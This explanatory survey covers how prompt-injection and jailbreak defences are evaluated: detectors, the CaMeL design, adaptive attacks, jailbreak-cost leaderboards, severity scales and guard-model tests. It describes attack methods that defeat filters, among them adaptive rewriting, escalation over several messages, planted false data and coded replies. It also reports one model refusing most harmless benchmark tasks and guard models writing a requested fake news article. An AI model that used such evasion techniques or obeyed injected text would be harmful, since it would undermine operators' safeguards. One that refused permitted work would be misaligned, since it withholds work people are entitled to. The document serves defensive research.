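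Other detectors miss far more. In tests for *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, caught 326 of 935 hidden instructions (34.9%). It caught none of 108 attacks that planted false data instead of instructions. False data, such as a wrong phone number, can look the same as real data.

Detectors also tend to do worse when the attack adapts to them. Ma and colleagues compared a standard fixed attack with one that a language model revised six times, knowing only how often each version had worked. These are the attack success rates for three filters protecting GPT-4o-mini:

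| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so the filters still helped. But PIGuard would have seemed perfect to anyone who tested it only with the fixed attack. It was weakest on tasks that left the action open, where the adaptive attack succeeded 54.2% of the time, three times as often as on fully specified tasks. When a user asks an assistant to act on a document, an attacker's text can pass for an ordinary part of that document.

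PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text it needed. The size of this drop depends heavily on the detector. A small classifier and PromptArmor both let 7.5% of the new attacks in *The Devil is in the Context* succeed, but the assistant completed 40% of its tasks with the classifier and 90% with PromptArmor.

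### CaMeL: limiting what untrusted text can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will fool the model and to limit what they can do. The best-known design is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to split an assistant between two language models.

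The privileged model sees the user's request but never the contents of web pages, emails or other outside material. It writes a plan as a short computer program. The quarantined model extracts information from the outside material but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

Suppose the teacher who booked a museum visit asks the chatbot to send the booking to a nearby hotel. The privileged model might write:

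```
page    = read_web_page(hotel_site)
address = quarantined_model("Find the hotel's email address", page)
send_email(address, booking)
```

If the page contains a hidden instruction to delete the booking, nothing happens, because the plan has no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one. An attacker could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the plan would then send the booking there. To prevent this, the interpreter attaches labels called capabilities to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written by the operator checks the labels and allows or denies the call. Here, the address came from an untrusted page and the booking is private, so a strict policy would stop the email.

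The split between the models guarantees what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls the plan can contain. Outside text may still influence which branch of the plan runs. If the plan is to book the cheaper of two hotels, a page with a false price can change which one is booked, but it can't add a third option.

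How well the CaMeL defence protects against false data depends on its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* measured how often planted data misled an assistant. The rate was 49.1% without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL but no policies, 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies and 0% with strict ones. According to the paper, writing a complete set of policies is much harder in real deployments than in a benchmark.

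CaMeL also leaves some threats to other defences. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that CaMeL trusts the user's request and does not check the text of the final answer. It therefore does not stop a user from jailbreaking the model. If malicious text on a hotel's page makes the quarantined model write an insult, the insult can appear in the chatbot's reply unless an output filter catches it. Private information can also leak indirectly, for example if the number of times a plan repeats a web request depends on a secret number.

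### What CaMeL costs

The strict policy in the hotel example would block the email even if the address were correct, because the interpreter has no information about the address except that it came from an untrusted page. The teacher would have to confirm the address or type it in. Harmless tasks also fail because the privileged model has to write the whole plan before the material has been read. It can't plan for "do all the tasks on my to-do list", for example, without seeing the list. Injections work best on tasks like this, so some of CaMeL's security comes from being unable to do them.

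Estimates of the loss in task performance vary. An early summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and chat tasks, with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate there at 67%. When Nikolaou and colleagues later ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49. Many of the other 48 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger planning model might fix, but the policies blocked at least 17.

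Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of their five models. Two less restrictive designs, Progent and ROPE, reduced completion by at most 7 percentage points and kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task. Ma and several of these colleagues also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

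In *The Devil is in the Context*, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 7.5% against PromptArmor, but the assistant completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each was measured on about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor, which could be chance, but the difference in completed tasks was far too large to be.

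Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen, with all the branches of the plan written in advance. CaMeLoT, another extension, checks a plan before any of it runs, so it can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network.

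The guarantee can fail when several assistants work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator fetched information about job applicants from one assistant and passed a summary to another, which was supposed to send it to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first assistant and the coordinator correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the last assistant, which treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

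The multi-CaMeL defense sends instructions and data between assistants through separate channels, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that contains outside data. The test used a version of the AgentDojo benchmark with several assistants and 949 attacks for each model.

| Attack success rate | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each assistant | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
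| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newest models probably still need such a defence, despite their results in the first column. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it had learned to associate the benchmark with attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack while completing most of the harmless tasks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak. In large-scale tests, adaptive attacks have succeeded at least some of the time against every leading model.

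## How is adversarial robustness evaluated?

A moderation classifier that catches 90% of violations may be good enough for ordinary traffic, where violations are rare and many people give up after one refusal. But an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. If a filter misses each attempt independently with probability $q$, at least one of $n$ attempts gets through with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, and the first success takes $1/q$ attempts on average. With a miss rate of 10%, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about an 88% chance of getting through at least once. A miss rate of 0.1% would be excellent in a moderation test, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would still have about a 63% chance. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 0.1% raises the average number of attempts needed from 10 to 1,000, which doesn't stop an attacker who can automate them.

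### Why real attempts are not independent

Sending a filter the same text twice usually produces the same verdict, so 20 copies of one attempt are worth little more than a single copy. Some goals are also harder to reach than others. Suppose a filter misses half of all attempts at one fifth of the forbidden goals and catches every attempt at the rest. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but 20 attempts at a randomly chosen goal now succeed only about 20% of the time instead of 88%. More generally, if $q$ varies between goals,

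$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-q)^n\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^n,$$

so putting the average miss rate into the formula overstates the average chance of success.

Attackers can learn from failed attempts. A visitor who wants a quiz answer from a museum's chatbot can reword the request after each refusal, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. The museum can limit the number of attempts, $n$, by blocking visitors after several flagged messages, unless they can open new accounts.

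Results from a public contest suggest that attempts to break AI models' safeguards vary widely in their chance of success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers the contest, held in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. These totals appear to be for that contest alone. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 1,260 would almost certainly succeed at least once. Only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others probably sent far fewer messages than average, but skill and the reuse of working attacks likely explain some of the gap too.

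### Static and adaptive attacks

A static test uses the same fixed set of attacks on every model, which makes it easy to run, repeat and compare across models. But real attackers can change what they send, and developers may already have patched their models against the prompts in a public test set, so a model may do well only because the attacks are old.

In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack to beat a particular defence. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack adaptive only if it repeatedly queries the target and uses the results to improve. By that definition, an attack spread over several messages is still static if the attacker would send the same messages whatever the model replied.

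Static and adaptive tests can give opposite results. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had mostly found attack success rates near zero. One of these defences marks text by its source, and another repeats the user's request. Against these two, static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an online contest the researchers held with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the static attack had always failed.

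These results can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each one's original test, and conditions differed between tests. They also tested each defence separately, whereas an operator might use several together. They wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's computation on a cluster of processors doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does. That is a sensible standard for calling something secure, but an operator may still value such a defence, since many attackers won't go to that much effort.

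Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the attacker's skill. Static tests remain useful for comparing models and for finding those that can't withstand even known attacks.

### Measuring effort

Since enough attempts may eventually beat almost any filter, evaluators often measure how much effort a successful attack takes. They can count the hours experts spend, the successes per thousand queries, or the money an attack costs.

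Robustness can be measured by the hours experts need to break a system, which include time spent thinking and rewriting that a count of messages leaves out. Anthropic, for example, had people attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters, for thousands of hours. But experts get more done in an hour than novices, and better tools let both work faster. If nobody succeeds, the total is a lower bound on the time those people would have needed.

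Successful attacks per thousand queries are easier to count. The totals from Gray Swan's contest give a rate of about 28. This rate depends on the participants as well as the models, because adding a thousand unskilled participants would lower it without making any model safer.

Both measures also depend on what counts as a success. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading AI companies, distinguishes a single toxic reply from a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information, even for a process that takes many exchanges with the model. It is far more useful than a single harmful reply to someone planning such a process.

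### What a universal jailbreak costs

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into new attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, chose another 500. The team tested these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

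Trying every combination on every request with four models would have taken more than two million attempts. The team therefore first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried these on 24 more requests, and tested only those that worked on at least half of the 24 on the full 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
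|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Knowing from experience what tends to work made a large difference. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model, but 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random combinations.

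The $58 is the amount spent on testing random combinations against Grok, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That isn't quite what an attacker would pay for the first one. To estimate this, Timm and colleagues imagined an attacker who tries combinations one at a time on eight requests, discards those that work on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about 100 requests to make sure that they are reliable. Slightly simplified, the expected cost is

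$$\text{cost}\approx c\,(8+95s)\cdot\frac{1}{u}\cdot r.$$

Here $c$ is the price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of combinations that pass the first check, and $u$ is the share that pass both checks. Each combination takes $8+95s$ attempts on average. If an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the first check, and 2% pass both, the attacker needs about 50 combinations with 17.5 attempts each, which costs about $44.

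The last factor, $r$, corrects for near-duplicates. Ten successful attacks that are variations on one idea exploit a single weakness, and an attacker who hasn't thought of that idea won't find any of them. The factor is 1 if the successful combinations have nothing distinctive in common, and it grows as they overlap more.

With this method, the cost ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists only $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, which appears to be another simple average. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. That is hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology,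 even among the expert's combinations.

The dollar cost of finding a jailbreak also depends on what the developer charges for the model, so an expensive model would look more robust than a cheap one with the same safeguards. Pricing explains little of the difference between Grok and Gemini, however. The average costs imply total spending of about $3,700 on one and $5,000 on the other, while Grok had three and a half times as many universal jailbreaks.

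FAR.AI found no working jailbreak for Claude or GPT, so the figure of $14,000 is a statistical estimate of the minimum cost. If none of $N$ random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that the share that would work is below about $3/N$, because a larger share would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. With 1,000 combinations, that limit is 0.3%, which is put into the cost formula to get the minimum. Testing more combinations without success would have raised it. The figure therefore partly reflects how many combinations FAR.AI tested, and it can't be used to tell which of the two models is more robust.

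Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they considered them too expensive to run at this scale, although they say these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

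The leaderboard is still strong evidence of a large gap between developers, since all four models faced the same attacks. The previous versions of Claude and GPT had no universal jailbreaks in these tests either. According to Davies, robustness increases with investment, and scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

### Current break rates

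Google and OpenAI have released newer models since July. Gray Swan, which Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports is offering $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models, also tests new releases itself. It measures the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. These are its results for three models from November 2026:

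| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 44% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer about biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 72% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only rough guides, but they show why a success rate of 2.9% per attempt is still a concern.

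The rates are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks for an earlier GPT model, because an attack that gets one forbidden answer may fail on most other requests in the same domain. The kinds of attack also differ. Gray Swan collects its attacks from contests in which people adapt to the models they are attacking, and it keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. If it then replays those attacks on each new model, the test is static for that model, and a person attacking the model directly might succeed more often.

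In the November contest itself, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At those rates, an attacker would need on average about 333 independent attempts to succeed against the first and nine against the second.

### Testing the same system with and without an attack

A high attack success rate can mean that attacks work well, or that the model would have answered the harmful requests anyway. MLCommons separates the two with its "resilience gap". It sends a system harmful requests in plain form, then sends requests altered by publicly known jailbreaks, and uses the same judge and rules to score both sets of replies:

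$$\text{resilience gap}=\text{safe replies without attack}-\text{safe replies under attack}.$$

If 80% of a system's replies are safe without an attack and 60% are safe under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points.

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm. Attacks lowered the grades of 35 of the models, and the average safety score fell by 19.8%. For five models that also accept images, the average fall was 25.3%. MLCommons did not publish which model had which result.

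Interpreting the gap also requires the starting score. A model that gives unsafe replies to half of all plain requests and half of the disguised ones has a gap of zero but is still unsafe. The four models whose grades did not fall could therefore have been very robust, or their grades could have been poor from the start.

The attacks are also static and limited to a single message, so the gap likely understates what a determined attacker could do. In early 2026, MLCommons published a method for classifying such attacks by how they work, so that organizations can show which kinds they have covered. It stressed that this was not a new benchmark.

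### When the judge is wrong

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge to score how fully each reply complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the reply passed on all three. Timm and colleagues compared the judge's results with human labels on 600 replies and found that it counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

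Those misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. An attack has to work on about 98% of the requests for the judge's measured success rate to average 75%. An attack that worked on 85% would probably not have counted as universal, so there may be considerably more universal jailbreaks than the published number.

In biology, the judge missed a third of the successful attacks. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every request would score 67% on average, below the threshold, which might help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in that domain. But the miss rate is estimated from only 60 successful attacks. The judge also missed 27% of successful attacks in the explosives domain, yet several attacks there still reached the threshold, so it is probably less likely to miss the complete and detailed answers that the best attacks produce.

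Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the ranking, because its error rates for Grok and Gemini were similar. For Claude and GPT, people checked 100 randomly chosen replies from an earlier version of each and found no successful attacks. The judge therefore probably didn't overlook frequent successes, although such a small sample could easily miss rare ones.

False successes matter more when an attacker needs only one success. If a judge wrongly scores 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, it has a 90% chance of reporting at least one success after 100 independent failures. An automated attack that keeps whatever the judge scores highly may even end up searching for the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't exploited the scoring.

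Errors by the judge can make the measured resilience gap smaller than the true one. MLCommons gives its judge a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If those are the shares of unsafe and safe replies, respectively, that the judge gets wrong, a true fall from 80% to 60% safe would be measured as a fall from about 60% to 49%, turning a 20-point gap into one of about 11 points. Using the same judge for both measurements keeps the comparison fair only if its error rates stay the same under attack, and they may not. MLCommons warns that average figures can mask poor performance on particular kinds of attack. It also says that the judge's error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions.

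Most judges also can't establish whether dangerous instructions would work. The people who labelled FAR.AI's replies were experienced red teamers but not weapons experts, and Timm and colleagues did not directly assess the information's accuracy. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer evidence that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so operators shouldn't count on jailbroken answers being worse.

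### How serious is a jailbreak?

A success rate counts an answer that any search engine could supply the same as one that only a few experts could write. In mid-2026, when Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 after a brief suspension, it proposed a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

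Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes the attacker further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is easier to find or already public |

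If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix or revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

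By the same logic, a jailbreak of one company's model could become less severe when a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. This makes sense as a measure of added risk, but a low severity score is therefore not evidence of a robust model. Similarly, a technique can score zero on discoverability if a trusted person reports it and keeps it confidential, but secrecy offers little protection if somebody else could find the technique in an afternoon.

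Other scales use different criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, part of a programme that pays for reports of jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10. The number of models and companies affected makes up 40% of the score, and the technique's flexibility across subjects and the danger of its output make up 30% each. A jailbreak that works on only one model would lose points on this scale but could still be rated critical on Anthropic's.

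It also matters who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, reports that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. With a published scale, both sides would at least have to say which part of the score they disagree about.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's axes.

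## Can an ordinary content filter stop an attacker?

An ordinary content filter stops many known jailbreaks, but it does much worse against an attacker who can find out what it blocks and try again. Xin and colleagues recently ran known jailbreaks through chatbots with filters on both prompts and replies, and nearly every attack was caught by at least one filter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, however, Young (2025) found that the best of ten guard models judged 91.0% of published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of new ones.

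### Known jailbreaks against six filters

Xin and colleagues collected 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a history of bomb technology. They disguised the harmful requests with ten published attacks and sent them to seven chatbots, though not in every combination.

They tested six filters, one at a time. OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard are content filters. PromptGuard and InjecGuard are small classifiers trained to detect attacks, and GradSafe checks a model's gradients for signs of a jailbreak. The sixth filter was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which classified texts as harmful or harmless.

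The table shows results for TAP, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until the target model complies. The target, the small open model Mistral-7B, complied 98% of the time, so nearly everything that got past the filters was harmful. The last column shows results for the harmless requests, without any attack.

| Filter | Prompts caught | Replies caught | Attacks past both checks | Harmless requests flagged |
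|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 71% | 34% | 28% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 87% | 69% | 8% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 20% | 2% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 27% | 33% | 55% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 89% | not applicable | 11% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 95% | 1% | 14% |

Being caught by "at least one filter" is a weak standard, because PromptGuard flagged every harmless request. An operator who blocked whatever any of the six filters flagged would therefore block all of those requests too. The o3 model was far better, but it flagged one harmless request in seven and took about seven seconds per item. Llama Guard offered the best compromise. Its false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, where few people ask about subjects like the history of bombs.

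Using the same filter to check both the prompt and the reply helps less than one might expect. OpenAI's service missed 29% of the prompts and 66% of the replies. Both checks missed 28% of the attacks, compared with about 19% ($0.29\times0.66$) if the misses had been independent. Nearly every prompt that the service missed therefore led to a reply that it also missed.

Checking the reply matters more when an attack hides the request well. When one attack presented requests to GPT-4o as encoded programming tasks, OpenAI's service flagged only 10% of the prompts but 59% of the replies, and Llama Guard flagged 39% and 85%. With Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several messages, Llama Guard instead flagged 95% of the prompts but only 11% of GPT-4o's replies, although the judge counted 43% of the attacks as successful. By the judge's count, Llama Guard missed at least 74% of the harmful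 replies.

Some of the published figures contradict each other, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. For one attack, PromptGuard supposedly caught 97% of the prompts but let 25% of the attacks through.

### When the attacker takes the filter into account

Xin and colleagues did not adapt the ten attacks in these tests to the filters. The attack called "Adaptive" adjusts to the chatbot instead, and five of the six filters caught all of its prompts to Mistral-7B.

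A small follow-up experiment gave TAP access to OpenAI's moderation service, so that it kept revising a prompt until the reply both fulfilled the request and passed the filter. Without a filter, TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time. With the filter, the original version succeeded 28.4% of the time and the adapted version 88.3%. The filter therefore blocked about 71% of otherwise successful attacks when the attacker ignored it, but less than 10% when the attacker adapted to it.

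The adapted attack needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but an extra round or two is little extra work for an automated attack. They tried this with only one filter, which was not the strongest. Llama Guard or o3 might have held up better, but Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which is a reason to doubt it.

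The study appeared in July 2026, but the newest chatbot in it is a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Newer models may refuse more of these old attacks by themselves. They are probably also better at following complicated instructions for disguising a reply, which would make harmful replies harder for an output filter to catch.

### New prompts against guard models

Young tested guard models only on prompts, so the results don't show how well output filters work. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Many of the new ones asked a suspicious question in professional language, such as a researcher's or a security tester's.

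The 91.0% and 33.8% figures are accuracy, not recall, so they depend partly on the share of harmless prompts in each set. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. The accuracy of a filter that never flagged anything would fall from 38% on the first set to 7% on the second.

Young's totals make it possible to estimate recall instead. Llama Guard 3, for instance, caught 204 of the 935 harmful prompts overall and judged 36 of the 145 new prompts correctly. At most ten of those 36 were harmless, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 harmful new prompts. That leaves between 168 and 178 of the 800 harmful published ones. The same calculation for four other models gives these ranges:

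| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Recall, published | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three best models really did much worse on the new prompts. But Llama Guard 3's recall was about the same on both sets, so its entire 26-point drop in accuracy could come from the sets' different shares of harmless prompts.

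Young thinks the best models may have seen some of the published prompts in training but says that the test can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style from the published ones, and a filter can fail on an unfamiliar style without having memorized anything.

Some of the apparent failures may not be mistakes by the guard model. One of the new attacks is a customer's plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. General safety policies don't forbid such pleas, so a guard model that allows this one is applying its policy correctly. The published set raises similar doubts because it includes many role-play prompts that tell a chatbot to ignore its rules. Such prompts may contain no forbidden request, which could help explain why Llama Guard 3 caught so few of them.

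The sample of new prompts is also small, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and Young wrote the prompts in styles that seemed likely to work. Each guard model classified each prompt once, so even the new prompts were a static test.

Two of the guard models sometimes answered a prompt instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. When Granite had to judge a request for a fake news article, it wrote the article. Users would not normally see this text, because the system only needs the guard model's label. But the operator has to decide in advance whether a missing label blocks the prompt or lets it through.

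The two studies' results are compatible. Xin and colleagues started with openly harmful requests and added disguises that were already public, and they could also detect an attack from the model's reply. Many of Young's new prompts contain neither an openly harmful request nor a conspicuous disguise. On the published prompts, Young's best models caught about as many attacks as Llama Guard did in the TAP test. Filters do well on the kinds of attack that researchers have already published, but this doesn't reliably predict how well they will do on other kinds.

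### When the disguise gives the attack away

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a disguise can even make a harmful prompt easier to catch. The paper introduces a guard model of the same name for finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide the harm in a request. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset. Someone who asks for ways to conceal large haircuts is asking for help with deceiving people, but a filter that doesn't recognize the term may miss the harm.

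Choi and colleagues used four jailbreak methods to disguise 480 specialized prompts. Llama Guard 3 and another guard model, Aegis-Guard, sometimes flagged more of the disguised prompts than the originals. The disguise didn't make the requests any more harmful, so they suggest that these models had missed the specialized harm and were reacting to the attack's "form".

Xin and colleagues' results fit this idea. Llama Guard caught 96% of their plain harmful requests, which were about familiar dangers, but a smaller share after eight of the nine attacks on Mistral-7B. A disguise usually helps to hide harm that the filter would otherwise recognize, but if the filter wouldn't recognize the harm anyway, the disguise may be the only suspicious thing about the prompt. A more direct test would be to disguise harmless prompts the same way and see whether the filter flags those too.

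There is less support for the idea that guard models generally miss specialized harm. These are F1 scores on ExpGuard's own test set and average scores on public benchmarks:

| Filter | Specialized prompts | Public prompts | Specialized replies | Public replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5 | 36.7 | 0.6 | 33.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 66.8 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 84.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
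| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 78.5 |

Scores from different test sets are only roughly comparable, but WildGuard did about as well on specialized content as on public benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 did worse on specialized prompts and better on specialized replies. OpenAI's service scored near zero, probably more because of its policy than its ability, since its main categories cover harms like violence and hate, not tax evasion or bad medical advice.

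ExpGuard also had an advantage, because the same process produced its specialized training data and the test set. When Choi and colleagues trained it without that data, its score on specialized prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's. Its score on replies fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. Specialized examples therefore seem to help a filter recognize harmful requests but are hardly needed for harmful replies.

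The labels are another weakness. Three language models voted on them, and human experts, all bank employees, checked only the financial part of the test set. In one example, two of the three models classed a question about a standard wrist test for carpal tunnel syndrome as harmful. A filter that allowed such a question would be marked as missing a violation.

Choi and colleagues then retrained ExpGuard with 270 disguised specialized prompts, and it outperformed all the other guard models on jailbreaks. But those prompts came from one of the four attack methods in the test, so the gain may be smaller against an unfamiliar method.

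### Replies in code

Better training data can fix some of these mistakes, but theorists have shown that others are unavoidable. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that look for particular words from filters that judge what a text means, and proves limits for the second kind.

One limit on filters is that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't prevent a filter from judging most programs correctly, or from blocking any program it can't judge.

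Their second result does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a museum's filter blocks the quiz answer, "1889", but allows the sentence "The café closes at five". If a visitor and the chatbot have agreed that the sentence stands for the answer, it reveals the answer, and a filter that judges meaning should block it. But a filter that checks only the reply can't detect such an agreement.

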